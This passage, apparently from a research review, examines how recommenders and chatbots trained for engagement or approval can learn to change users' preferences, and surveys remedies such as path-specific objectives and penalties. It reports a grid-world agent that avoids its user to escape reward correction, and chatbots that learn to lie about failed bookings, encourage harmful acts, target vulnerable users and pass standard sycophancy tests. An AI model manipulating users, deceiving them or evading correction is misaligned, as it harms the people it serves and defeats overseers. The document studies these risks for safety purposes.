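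The limit on how far and how fast preferences change compares the average user state under the system's policy with the average under a baseline policy. For a tutoring program, the baseline could be a human tutor. The distance between the two averages must stay below a cap at every step, and its sum over time must stay within a budget. But comparing averages can miss large changes. A system equally likely to push a centrist to the far left or the far right would leave her average position unchanged and so use none of its budget.

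The retrospective endorsement test has the same weakness as final reward, because Bob endorses his conversion once it has happened. The other constraints would have to rule out this case. Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a sketch and do not specify the distance measures, caps or baselines, so nobody can yet say how much influence it would permit.

Their constraints are examples of meta-preferences, which are preferences about how one's own preferences should change. Meta-preferences can distinguish Diana, who may have installed the trainer because she wants to become someone who exercises, from Bob, who never asked for conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues agree that letting people directly score changes in their preferences would be an improvement. But meta-preferences can change too. The woman who told her assistant to refuse unhealthy food expressed a meta-preference, and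 when she later asks it to forget the rule, the assistant again has to decide whether to obey her earlier or her current self.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that the answer should depend on why the preference changed. If later decisions reflect better-formed preferences, the system should follow them, but it may be right to ignore other changes. Tomašev and colleagues adopt another approach from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, which gives weight to a person's past, present and future selves. In the news example, a sensational story scores 0.3 by the reader's old taste and 0.8 by her new one, while a dry story scores 0.5 by both. An app that averages the two tastes would stick to dry reporting only if the old taste had more than 60% of the weight, and averaging alone doesn't determine what that weight should be.

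### Changed beliefs and changed tastes

Some of the difficulty comes from treating beliefs and tastes as one thing. Suppose a reader learns from an accurate story that her car may have faulty brakes, and she now clicks on recall notices she would have ignored before. The story changed her beliefs but not her wish to stay safe. If $\theta$ includes both beliefs and tastes, initial reward scores a recall notice by how she would have valued it before she read the story, and the constrained objective rules out the story unless she would have learned about the brakes anyway.

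Carroll and colleagues let $\theta$ cover beliefs because current methods for learning what people want can't cleanly separate beliefs from wants. But they think it odd to call a change of belief a change in someone's reward function. They suggest, as one option, scoring each step as the person would if her beliefs were correct. A recall notice would then score highly from the start. A false story about the brakes might lead to just as many clicks, but the fear it caused would add nothing to its score.

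Kanwal and Tran give beliefs their own variable, $b_t$, and require that the expected error in any belief that shapes preferences never increases:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{E}(b_{t+1})\big] \leq \mathcal{E}(b_t).$$

They apply this only to factual errors, not to moral disagreements. In their earlier research, correcting students' mistaken theories about learning changed the kind of education the students wanted, and on this view such influence is legitimate. The rule could also prohibit a feed that misleads people with true stories, for instance by showing so many crimes that readers overestimate the crime rate. But someone would have to measure readers' beliefs and decide which are correct. Taken literally, the rule would also prohibit a teacher from using a simplification that misleads students for a week but helps them afterwards.

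Separating beliefs from tastes helps most in cases like Bob's, where the new preference depends on a false belief. It helps little with the news reader, who can develop a taste for sensational stories without believing anything false. An app rewarded for clicks would still benefit from giving her that taste.

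## Can training remove the incentive?

A company could keep counting clicks but stop rewarding the news app for those it gained by changing the reader's taste. Training would then need an estimate of what she would have clicked on if her taste had not changed. The earliest proposals for estimating this came from work on a related problem, in which an agent interferes with its own reward function.

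### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate that problem with a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. One number sets the reward for each rock in that area and another sets the reward for each diamond. Each number is either −1 or +1. The designers want diamonds, but the agent is initially rewarded for rocks. If the agent visits the user, the numbers change to what the designers intended. The agent can also flip a number itself by standing on the tile that stores it.

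| Agent | How it scores a plan | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | By the reward function in force at each step | Sets both numbers to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| TI-considering | By today's reward function, expecting that a changed function would guide its later choices | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| TI-ignoring | By today's reward function, as if that function would guide all its later choices | Lets the user correct the numbers, then collects diamonds |
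| Direct learning | By the reward the user intends, which it infers from the user's corrections | Goes to the user at once, then collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual | By the reward function the user would have set if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | Collects diamonds |

Time inconsistency (TI) arises when an agent's later choices follow a different reward function from its present ones. The TI-considering agent avoids the user because a correction would make it collect diamonds, which its present reward function scores badly. The TI-ignoring agent does not account for the change in reward function when it plans, so it has no reason to avoid the correction or tamper with the numbers.

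Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most of these remedies can't protect a recommender's user. They point out that a recommender's reward function is fixed, since a click is worth 1 whoever makes it. The user's preferences determine whether she clicks, so she is part of the transition function. They therefore class user tampering as "transition tampering" rather than reward tampering.

The TI-considering, direct-learning and counterfactual designs all assume that the hidden quantity they protect is "uninformative", meaning it doesn't affect what happens next in the environment. This holds in the grid world, where the designers' wish for diamonds has no effect on the rocks. It fails for a recommender, because a reader's preferences affect her click history, which the recommender needs in order to learn.

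The TI-ignoring design doesn't need that assumption, so Kasirzadeh and Evans consider it more promising. For a recommender, it means building an explicit model of the user's preferences and rewarding the engagement that the model predicts. They think the hard part is building a good enough model and keeping it up to date.

They don't discuss a further difficulty. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues prove their claim about TI-ignoring agents only for "private" reward functions, meaning that the function in force can't directly affect the rest of the environment. If a reader's preferences replace that function, they are not private, because they also affect how often she opens the app and how long she stays.

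### Rewarding predicted clicks

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues had proposed the same remedy for their example of an algorithm that chooses posts. The designers train a separate model of the user's preferences, freeze it, and reward the algorithm for the clicks that the model predicts. Changing the user's opinion then cannot change the reward for a given post. In the causal influence diagram, no path runs from the posts through the influenced opinion to the reward, so the algorithm has no instrumental control incentive (ICI) on that opinion. It still gets the most reward by showing posts that suit the user's original tastes.

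The remedy works only if the model predicts what the original user would click on. Suppose the company trains the model on readers who each saw thirty sensational stories in a row. They clicked on 30% of the first five and 80% of the rest, or about 72% overall. Because that average includes clicks made after the readers' tastes changed, the frozen model would rate sensational stories above dry ones, which get 50%, and the app would show them from the start.

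Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would receive if the user saw it on its own. A company could do this by training only on the first story each reader saw, where the click rate for sensational stories is still 30%. But it would have to discard 29 of every 30 records, and it would learn little about what any particular reader likes.

A frozen model also goes out of date. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a user who develops an interest in politics of her own accord and clicks on political posts whenever they appear. The system would keep recommending few of them, because its model describes someone who didn't care about politics.

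The company could refresh the model every month, but the effect would depend on how the app plans. If it plans as though the present model will always be in force, it has no incentive to influence the next one. If it takes the refresh into account, it resembles the agent that avoided the user to protect its reward for rocks. It would score next month's stories by this month's tastes, so it could also cause lock-in, because it would gain by keeping the reader from developing interests that a later version would serve.

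Without the privacy assumption, the original incentive can return. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader normally reads thirty stories a month but would read sixty if she acquired a taste for sensational news. The app scores every story by her original taste. If it shows her only dry stories, she reads thirty and the total score is 15. If it shows her five sensational stories first, she acquires the new taste and goes on to read 55 dry ones, for a total of $1.5 + 27.5 = 29$. The app gains by changing her taste because the new taste keeps her reading, even though the app never gets credit for a click that the new taste produced.

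Some recent systems instead train against a user model that changes, as in *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*. A more realistic simulator better trains a system to serve a user whose interests change, and also to change those interests.

### Leaving out one kind of effect

Farquhar and colleagues offer a more general method in their 2022 paper on path-specific objectives. They divide the state into a "delicate" part $Z$, such as the user's preferences, and a "robust" part $S$, which is everything else. A part of the state is delicate if deliberate influence can easily harm it and it is hard to write a reward for. The reward may be hard to write because nobody can rank the possible values, or because it would be wrong for a company to enforce a ranking, as with political views.

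The agent then counts the effects of its actions on reward, except for those that pass through the delicate state. To score an action $a$, the designers choose a default action $\bar a$ and assume some policy $\pi$ for the later steps. They work out how the delicate state would have evolved after the default action, written $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$. They then calculate the total reward if the agent took action $a$ but the delicate state evolved as it would have after $\bar a$:

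$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}.$$

The formal definition states the objective as the difference made by choosing $a$ instead of $\bar a$ along the permitted paths. Proposition 1 shows that this difference equals the expression above, up to a constant that is the same for every action, and that the resulting diagram admits no ICI on the delicate state. The proof removes every arrow by which the agent's actions could reach later values of $Z$, directly or through $S$. This leaves no directed path from the decision to $Z$, so the graphical criterion rules out an ICI.

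This closes the gap that the frozen model left. If the reader's taste is delicate and the default is a dry story, the app has to calculate how long she would stay with her original taste, which is thirty stories. Opening with five sensational stories then scores $1.5 + 12.5 = 14$, less than the 15 for showing only dry stories.

The method is also less drastic than *MONA*, which trains the agent to be short-sighted, so that foresight comes only from an overseer's approval. A path-specific agent can still plan ahead to show a reader where the sports pages are, as long as the benefit doesn't come from changing what she wants.

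Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the behaviour with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person stands on the short path to it, beside a river.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, and the task ends | Reward 1, and the task ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, and the task ends |
| Barge | The person falls into the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

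An ordinary agent barges the person into the river and takes the short way, for a reward of 10. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate. When it evaluates barging, it calculates the later reward as if the person were still on the path, where the short way achieves nothing. So it takes the long way and gets a reward of 1.

If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by making the agent move at random a tenth of the time, so that it sometimes barged by accident. It earned 1.43 on average, or 0.9 after a penalty of 11 for each time it barged. The ordinary agent would earn −1 with that penalty. In this example the designers could simply have added the penalty to the reward. The method is for cases where they can't, because nobody can write down what a reader's political opinions ought to be.

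People rarely end up in rivers by accident, but every story a recommender shows may shift the reader's taste a little, whatever the reason for showing it. An app that evaluates each story by her taste when it is shown has no incentive to create a taste for sensational news. But if she drifts into one, sensational stories will score 0.8 against 0.5 for other stories, and the app will show her more of them.

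### Choosing what would have happened anyway

The result depends on how the designers estimate the natural course of the delicate state. Farquhar and colleagues give three options. The most principled is for the designers to pick a policy they trust and simulate how the user would change under it. If they can't simulate the user well enough, they can write a rule for how the state tends to change, for example that interest in politics rises before an election. The crudest option is to hold the state fixed at a recorded value, which is reasonable when little change is likely.

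Whichever they choose, the estimate must not depend, even indirectly, on the action they are evaluating. For example, the incentive would return if the estimate included a rule that readers grow fonder of whatever they have just read, and that rule was applied to the stories the app might show.

Farquhar and colleagues show that several older proposals are versions of their method. Rewarding clicks predicted by a frozen preference model amounts to holding the delicate state fixed. Context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment, simulates another policy imperfectly, because learners eventually return to copies they have already affected and the copies drift apart.

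A company usually can't measure a path-specific effect by experimenting on users, however many it has. Suppose a story leads a reader to subscribe to a newsletter, which brings her back to the app more often and also changes her taste. The designers want to count the extra visits but not the clicks that result from her changed taste. To separate the two effects, they would need to observe a reader who visits as often as she would if she subscribed but has the taste she would have if she didn't, which is impossible because each reader either subscribes or doesn't.

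Farquhar and colleagues rely on earlier work on causal graphs, which showed that an experiment can't identify an action's effect on the reward along only the paths that count if the action changes a variable that influences the reward both along one of those paths and along one that doesn't count. This problem doesn't arise for effects within a single step. For effects over several steps, the designers need extra assumptions about how the user works. They can make those assumptions true in a simulation, where a programmer can copy an unsubscribed reader's taste into a subscribed one. On a real platform, the protection depends on how accurate the model of the user is.

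### Drift without an incentive

Farquhar and colleagues ran their recommendation test on the news service that Krueger and colleagues had simulated, which has ten types of user, ten types of article and a selection process that copies the most successful recommenders. Farquhar's team ran the simulation for 2,000 steps and repeated it with 100 random seeds.

The researchers treated users' interests as delicate but their loyalty as robust, because they thought it acceptable for a service to try to earn loyalty by being good. They changed only the score used to choose which recommenders to copy. One version calculated it with users' original interests, another with the interests that random recommendations would have produced, and another with a rule that each user's interest in their favourite topic slowly grows.

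All three versions reduced the drift in interests by a similar amount, with the random-recommendation baseline doing slightly better than the others. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping looked better at first because it slowed learning, and inaccurate recommenders cause less drift. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and drift ended up higher than with ordinary training.

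None of the methods stopped the drift, because an accurate recommender shows people their favourite topics most often, and in this simulation that is enough to strengthen those interests. Removing the incentive removes only the extra drift that comes from selecting recommenders that cause drift.

For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate state is also stable. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which comes apart if someone presses the right spots but survives careless handling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people are already pulled in many directions. They acknowledge that it takes extensive evidence to show that a state is stable, while one example can show that it isn't.

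Their own counterexample is a user whose current beliefs make radicalising content the most interesting to him. Suppose he clicks on extreme commentary with probability 0.6 and on ordinary news with probability 0.5. A path-specific agent shows him the commentary because it suits his present views, and he becomes more extreme. The agent neither gains nor loses from this change, so it has no incentive to avoid causing it.

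That indifference can make matters worse when the change would have reduced the agent's clicks. If designers classed trust as delicate, the app would show clickbait, just as it does under initial reward. Designers have to leave trust in the robust part of the state, as the researchers did with loyalty, so that losing it still lowers the app's reward.

The stability of a user's opinions may depend partly on how she responds to the recommender. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) presents a model in which a user who always clicks can drift far from her original opinion, while one who gradually uses the service less drifts back. She can also adjust how quickly she cuts down to limit the drift while keeping some of the benefit. But she has to notice that her opinion is changing, and if she enjoys her new taste, she may see no need to correct it.

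Farquhar and colleagues also discuss an objection by Armstrong and Gorman, who argue that an agent may systematically influence a delicate state even when the diagram shows no incentive. This can happen when the delicate state carries information about the reward. Suppose sensational stories give readers a taste for scandal and also teach them who the celebrities are. The designers class the taste as delicate and the knowledge as robust. In the app's records, the readers who know who the celebrities are are exactly those who have acquired the taste, and they click on eight in ten sensational stories.

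Those records fit two explanations equally well: the extra clicks come from the taste for scandal, or they come from knowing the celebrities' names. If the learned model attributes the clicks to the taste, holding the taste fixed removes them from the calculation, and the app shows dry reporting. If the model attributes them to knowing the names, holding the taste fixed changes nothing. The app still expects 21.5 clicks from thirty sensational stories, and it gives readers the taste even though its diagram shows no path through it. To find out which explanation is right, the company would need readers who know the celebrities but have no taste for scandal.

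### Penalising shifts in preferences

An alternative is to leave the incentive in place and make it less profitable. The 2022 study by Carroll and colleagues does this by adding two terms to the reward for engagement. One scores the chosen items by the user's initial preferences. The other scores them by the preferences she would have developed with random recommendations, which the researchers use as an approximation to having no recommender at all. With $u_t$ for her actual preferences, $u_0$ for her initial ones and $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ for those under random recommendations, the agent maximises the expected sum over time of

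$$\hat r_t(u_t) + \hat r_t(u_0) + \hat r_t(u_t^{\text{rnd}}).$$

This objective combines real-time reward, initial reward and something close to natural-shift reward. Carroll and colleagues describe the combination as hedging, because they don't trust any one of the three to capture what is good for users.

In the news example, if the reader's taste would have stayed the same without the app, each dry story scores 0.5 on all three terms, or 1.5 in total. A sensational story scores 0.3 on each of the two terms that use her old taste, plus the rate at which she actually clicks on it. Changing her can therefore raise the app's score only if she would then click on more than nine in ten sensational stories, rather than more than five in ten, so eight in ten is no longer enough. If she would click on 95% of them, the app would still gain by changing her, provided it had more than 65 stories to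 show. Doubling the weight on the two old-taste terms would remove the incentive even if she clicked on every sensational story. The right weight thus depends on how often a changed user would click, which designers may not know.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle. All of them start near 130°, and the built-in attractors are at 80° and 270°, where users choose less randomly. Even random recommendations made preferences drift somewhat, but towards the attractor that the engagement-maximising recommenders led users away from.

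A real company can't observe preferences, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them. They had 10,000 interaction histories of ten steps each and used 7,500 for training. The model predicted a user's next preferences from the items she had seen and chosen so far, then used an assumed formula to turn those preferences into a predicted choice. It was trained to match its predicted choices to the real ones. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers had the model simulate a choice, added that choice to the history, and repeated.

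The model predicted preferences almost as well as a method given an exact description of how the simulated users worked. It also worked when the formula for users' choices was somewhat inaccurate. But the main comparison gave the recommenders direct access to the simulated users, so errors in the model could not affect the result.

| Recommender | Engagement | Score by initial preferences | Score by preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
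|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The penalised long-term recommender kept users much closer to their initial preferences and to the course they would have taken with random recommendations. Its high sum is weak evidence that users were better off, because it was trained to maximise that sum. Its engagement is more informative. It was 30% lower than the ordinary long-term recommender's, and lower even than the ordinary myopic one's. A company that adopted a long horizon to increase engagement would have lost the whole gain by adding the penalty.

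The penalised myopic recommender, by contrast, beat the ordinary myopic one on all three measures. That may be luck, since Carroll and colleagues describe the behaviour of myopic systems under this objective as somewhat arbitrary.

The penalty can also miss changes, because it compares only how different versions of the user would score the items she was shown. If a feed of dry reporting moved a reader's politics from left to right, but both versions of her would click on dry reporting equally often, the penalty would be zero. Yet it penalises welcome changes, such as a listener's growing love of jazz, unless the designers add them to the list of shifts they consider safe.

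When the researchers trained recommenders on the learned user model instead, the penalised long-term one did almost as well, with a true sum of 15.52. The unpenalised one had a true sum of 3.36, but the learned model estimated it at 7.17. The model also overestimated the sum for the unpenalised recommender from the main comparison, at 8.91 instead of 6.33. It still ranked both penalised recommenders far above both unpenalised ones, so a company could have used it to tell which to avoid. But it made the manipulative recommenders look less harmful than they were, which is a more dangerous error in a safety check than overstating harm.

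### How large must the penalty be?

More recent work uses control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that respond to inputs. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) derives a condition for when a penalty is large enough. In the paper's model, a user's opinions respond to the recommendations, her friends, and her own inner beliefs. The recommender plans over an unlimited horizon. It is rewarded when its recommendations agree with users' opinions, and penalized for extreme opinions, for opinions that move away from where they would have settled without the recommender, and for pushing content too strongly.

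For one user and one topic, let $x$ be the opinion, with 0 as neutral, and $u$ the recommendation. Let $w_E$ be the weight on engagement, $w_P$ on extremity, $w_D$ on deviation and $w_X$ on strong recommendations. The condition is

$$w_P + w_D > \frac{w_E^2}{4 w_X}.$$

The right-hand side comes from the largest net reward the recommender can get at a given opinion $x$. Agreement adds $w_E x u$ and the penalty on the recommendation subtracts $w_X u^2$, so the best immediate recommendation is $u = w_E x / 2w_X$, which gives a net reward of $w_E^2 x^2 / 4w_X$. This reward and the penalties for extreme opinions both grow with the square of the opinion. If the penalties grow faster, the recommender loses more than it gains from users with extreme opinions. If $w_P + w_D$ and $w_X$ both equal 1, the weight on engagement has to stay below 2. A company that doubles the weight on engagement needs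 four times the penalty on opinions.

When the condition holds, Mariano and Frasca prove that there is a unique best policy, under which opinions settle down. When engagement has too much weight, there may be no best policy, because the recommender can always increase its reward by making opinions more extreme. These results support using penalties even with very long horizons. But opinions may still settle somewhere other than where they would have without the recommender, because the penalty on deviation discourages such a change but does not forbid it. The model also assumes that the recommender observes every user's opinions directly, which the researchers who inferred preferences from choices could not do.

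*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) considers a simpler remedy, which leaves the objective alone and occasionally shows users content that differs from their current opinion. It simulates 100 people over 30 steps to examine how the amount of such content affects engagement and polarisation. The variety weakens the loop in which recommendations reinforce the opinions that prompted them, although the paper calls choosing the content at random a crude solution. The remedy's effect also depends on how people react to opposing views, and under the backlash rule, opposing posts meant to calm users would polarise them.

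## Do real recommenders and chatbots fit the models?

The agent that learned to polarise simulated readers had ideal conditions. A click on the thirtieth post counted almost as much as a click on the first, the agent could practise on as many readers as it needed, and the readers did change. Companies publish little about whether their recommenders change people, but they do publish rewards, discount factors and training methods, so we can check which of the agent's conditions working systems meet.

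*RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a video recommender built at Pinterest. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* describes a music-streaming recommender from the Russian company AI VK. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese video company Kuaishou matches viewers with authors, to whom viewers can send paid gifts. These three systems plan, meaning they estimate how a recommendation affects the rewards from later ones. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* describes a fourth system, which runs on Pinterest's home feed. It only predicts what a user will do after opening an item, and ranks items by that prediction.

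| System | Reward | Horizon | What the state or input records | Training data | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest videos | Predicted probability that the user saves the video | γ = 0.75, or about 4 videos | A summary of the user's interests, recent videos and the user's responses | Simulator built from logs | 15.81% more videos watched for ten seconds or longer |
| AI VK music | 1 for a like, plus up to 0.1 for the share of the track played | γ = 0.9, or about 10 tracks | Listening history | Logs only | Higher estimated reward per session, with no live test |
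| Kuaishou live streams | Clicks, longer views, follows and gifts | γ = 0.9, or about 10 encounters with the same author | Features of the user and author, and their history together | Live traffic | 38.64% more revenue |
| Pinterest home feed | Later actions such as saves and downloads | Rest of the session | Engagement history | Logs | 0.36% more sessions with a meaningful action |

The endless version of the news app gains by changing its reader only if its discount factor is above about 0.833. The Pinterest video system's discount factor is below that, while those of the music and live-stream systems are above it. For the strong-left reader, a discount factor of 0.9 is high enough if her polarisation is permanent, but not if the gain halves every 14 steps. Both readers are invented, so these comparisons give only a sense of scale. They suggest that the real systems' discount factors are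 high enough for them to gain from quick and lasting changes to users, but not from slow or short-lived ones.

The reported gains measure behaviour rather than tastes, and they are hard to compare. The Pinterest video system was tested against a ranking by predicted saves alone, and its saves rose by only 3.69%. The confidence interval for Kuaishou's revenue gain runs from 13% to 60%, and when the company used the method for short videos, weekly retention rose by 0.021%. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), YouTube's reinforcement-learning recommender changed watch time by less than one percent in live tests.

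### Predicting a long-term outcome

Planning is difficult to deploy, so some companies predict a long-term outcome and rank items by that prediction in a single step. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a recommender that ranks items partly by the probability that a user will save them and return to them, possibly days later. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes one that combines the chance that a listener will try an item with a forecast of how strong a listening habit she will form.

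A recommender that scores one recommendation at a time can't predict that five sensational stories together will change a reader. But a listening habit is a change in the listener, so a system that ranks items by the habits it predicts will favour items that create them. Repeated retraining can also make a system that predicts one step at a time behave almost as if it were planning.

The reward for Pinterest's home feed comes even closer to a goal of changing people. It doubles the weight of training examples in which a user engaged with an item unlike any of their known interests. The share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of interest rose by 0.18%. The designers chose to encourage broader interests in the hope of keeping people on the platform, so the ranker did not have to learn that this might work. Many users may welcome the result, but the change in their interests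 is meant to increase engagement, so it is close to user tampering in Kasirzadeh and Evans's broad sense.

Another Pinterest experiment shows why the length of measurement matters. The researchers penalised items that users opened and abandoned within a second. Overall figures for the home feed improved, but when the researchers measured for longer, they found that engagement and retention were falling among less active users. They then set a shorter threshold for those users, and the trend turned positive.

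Reinforcement learning doesn't always involve a long horizon, either. In *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), Kuaishou trained its main recommender, OneRec, on a reward called the P-Score, which raised time spent in the app by 0.26%. The AI VK researchers argue that such training teaches a recommender to agree with the ranking model that supplies its rewards, not to optimise long-term reward. In *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), Kuaishou also trained on responses from live users, partly because a learned reward model is open to reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Training on live responses raised time in the app by 0.299%, compared with 0.269% using the reward model. Live feedback removes one source of error, but if recommendations change users, the next round of training data will include the changed users.

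### What a learner needs to find a tampering policy

To learn to change users for later reward, a system has to try the right sequences of recommendations, or find them in its data. It has to credit those sequences with rewards that may arrive weeks later. Its data also has to include users who changed.

Logs make the first of these difficult. Suppose a news app has been choosing stories at random, with one in ten sensational. Only one reader in 100,000 will have seen five sensational stories in a row at the start, or about 400 readers on a platform with 40 million. The AI VK music system learns from logs by importance weighting, which gives more weight to logged sequences that the new policy is more likely to produce. If the news app used this method to evaluate a policy that always opens with five sensational stories, it would have to count each of those 400 readers 100,000 times, so a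 few unusual readers could greatly change the result.

The AI VK researchers limit this noise by capping the number of steps they reweight. Beyond the cap, a recommendation gets credit for the results that followed under the old recommender. A plan that creates a taste and then exploits it would therefore look less valuable than it is, unless the old recommender already exploited that taste.

Q-learning can learn from less data. If each reader were shown thirty random stories, about 18% would see at least five sensational ones. Q-learning can combine these readers' later clicks with other readers' early ones, as long as the state includes how many sensational stories each reader has seen. But no method can use logs to learn reliably about actions that the old recommender never took.

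The Pinterest video system uses Q-learning and explores in a simulator, so its mistakes there don't affect real users. A fifth of the time, it picks at random from the quarter of candidate videos with the highest estimated value, with better videos more likely to be picked. It is therefore unlikely to try a long run of videos that the user dislikes, such as the opposing posts in the polarisation experiment. Its starting point and rewards come from the existing recommender, which also keeps its behaviour close to that recommender's.

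The simulator limits what the agent can learn about influence. Trained on 700 million logged sessions, the simulator predicts a user's response to one video at a time. Within a simulated session, the summary of the user's interests stays fixed, and only the list of recent videos and responses changes. The agent can therefore exploit a change in taste only if the simulator has learned that recent videos affect the next response.

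The simulator may also include influence that doesn't exist in real users. In real logs, people who have just watched five sensational videos often liked such videos already. If the model represents the videos as the cause of that interest, the agent can learn to create a taste in simulated users that real users would never acquire.

Kuaishou's live-stream system comes closest to meeting all three needs. It explores on live traffic by sometimes choosing at random. It discounts future rewards by encounter rather than by day, so a gift that arrives five encounters later keeps 59% of its value whether those encounters take a week or three months. Its records also include people who moved from clicking on an author to following them and then to sending gifts. Li and colleagues designed the system to strengthen users' attachment to authors, which they found was associated with higher revenue.

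Even so, assigning credit over long gaps is error-prone. Kuaishou could reconstruct only 47% of consecutive encounters from its logs, so Li and colleagues trained a model to predict the next state. They derive an upper bound on how much the model's errors can distort the estimated long-term value. The bound grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 10,000 at 0.99. The system also controls only how highly each author ranks, so it can make an author more familiar to a viewer but can't arrange a sequence of arguments or stories.

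On Pinterest's home feed, people do part of the long-range credit assignment. The researchers looked for behaviour that preceded a move from at most one active day a week to at least three, which about 4% of the low-activity users made. They then chose rewards that predicted this move. The ranker doesn't have to link an item to what happens weeks later, because its designers have built that link into the reward. But they found the link by correlation, so some of the rewarded behaviour may be a sign of growing interest rather than a cause of it.

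### How much does the graphical condition tell us?

These systems can be read as confirming the formal warning. All three planners store a history of behaviour and take their reward from what users do later. If recommendations also affect tastes, these systems have the causal path that makes tampering "learnable". Horizons may also grow. Ben Ayed and colleagues want to extend their system across sessions, and *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a YouTube system that already chooses whole lists of videos to maximise long-term satisfaction.

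A sceptic can accept every arrow in the diagram and still argue that we can infer little from it about what the systems learn, because the same path exists whether the discount factor is 0.75 or 0.999, and whether the agent explores freely or stays close to an old recommender.

The sceptic's view is more plausible for the Pinterest video system and the music system, whose short horizons and limited exploration make them unlikely to learn an elaborate plan like the polarising one. The argument is weaker for Kuaishou's live streams, where the system can learn from changes that unfold over many encounters. The published results don't show whether the sceptic is right in either case, because nobody has compared the learned policy with one trained on users whom recommendations can't influence.

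Pinterest could run an approximate version of that comparison in its own simulator. The agent would still see the whole session, but the simulated user would respond to each video as if the session had just begun. Training the original agent took two days, so the comparison would not take long. The change would remove both boredom and any acquired taste, so the researchers would have to separate their effects. The comparison would also test only the kinds of influence built into the simulator.

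### Chatbots trained on approval

Chatbots can influence people with arguments, flattery and lies, as well as by choosing what to show them. In each round of Williams and Carroll's 2024 experiment on approval, a chatbot talked to simulated users, a second language model generated each user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating, and the researchers trained the chatbot on those ratings. Most experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. The 28 scenarios fell into four groups.

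| Situation | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful | Encouragement | To encourage it, even when it involved violence or drugs |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
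| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in the larger Gemma-2 models, up to 27 billion parameters. In the therapy scenario, models learned to single out the vulnerable 2% of users even without an explicit statement that a user was gullible.

The scenario with the undecided user is the closest to tampering by a recommender, because the model's first reply affects what the user does, which affects the rating of a later reply. Williams and Carroll acknowledge that the feedback in this scenario is unrealistic. In the other scenarios, the model mostly exploited weaknesses that users already had. Conversations lasted only one or two turns. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly. The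 experiment is strong evidence that training for user approval can reward manipulation, but it doesn't show that a longer horizon makes manipulation worse.

The obvious safeguards worked only partly. Safety examples had little effect in the therapy scenario, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped more, but in the booking scenario this led to subtler attempts to discourage the user from booking instead of lies. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model's scores matched the original model's, because those tests rarely include the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour.

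Later simulations suggest that the problem extends beyond thumbs-up ratings. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences. Although they told the models to stay truthful, a 7.5% gain in engagement on social media came with 188.6% more disinformation, and a 4.9% gain in votes in elections came with 22.3% more disinformation. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) uses simulated users who give only friendly feedback and accept refusals without complaint. If a model can drift under those conditions, filtering out users who reward bad behaviour will not be enough to prevent drift.

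Simulated users have their own flaws, though. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) found that a setting meant to control only how long a simulated user browses also affects what that user likes, and that the error carries over into measures of satisfaction. A researcher could mistake such an error for an effect of the recommender.

Much of the evidence about the long-term effects of recommenders that include language models comes from simulations. In *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation*, Xia, Peng and Wang (2026) use a language model to choose categories of content and a reinforcement-learning agent to choose items within them. After each session, the language model writes advice based on what happened, and advice from sessions with high total reward is more likely to guide later ones. A strategy for changing users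 could spread through this advice, which an auditor could at least read. But the researchers trained and tested the system entirely on simulated users. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) uses simulated users whose profiles change in response to recommendations, a feature any test for tampering would need.

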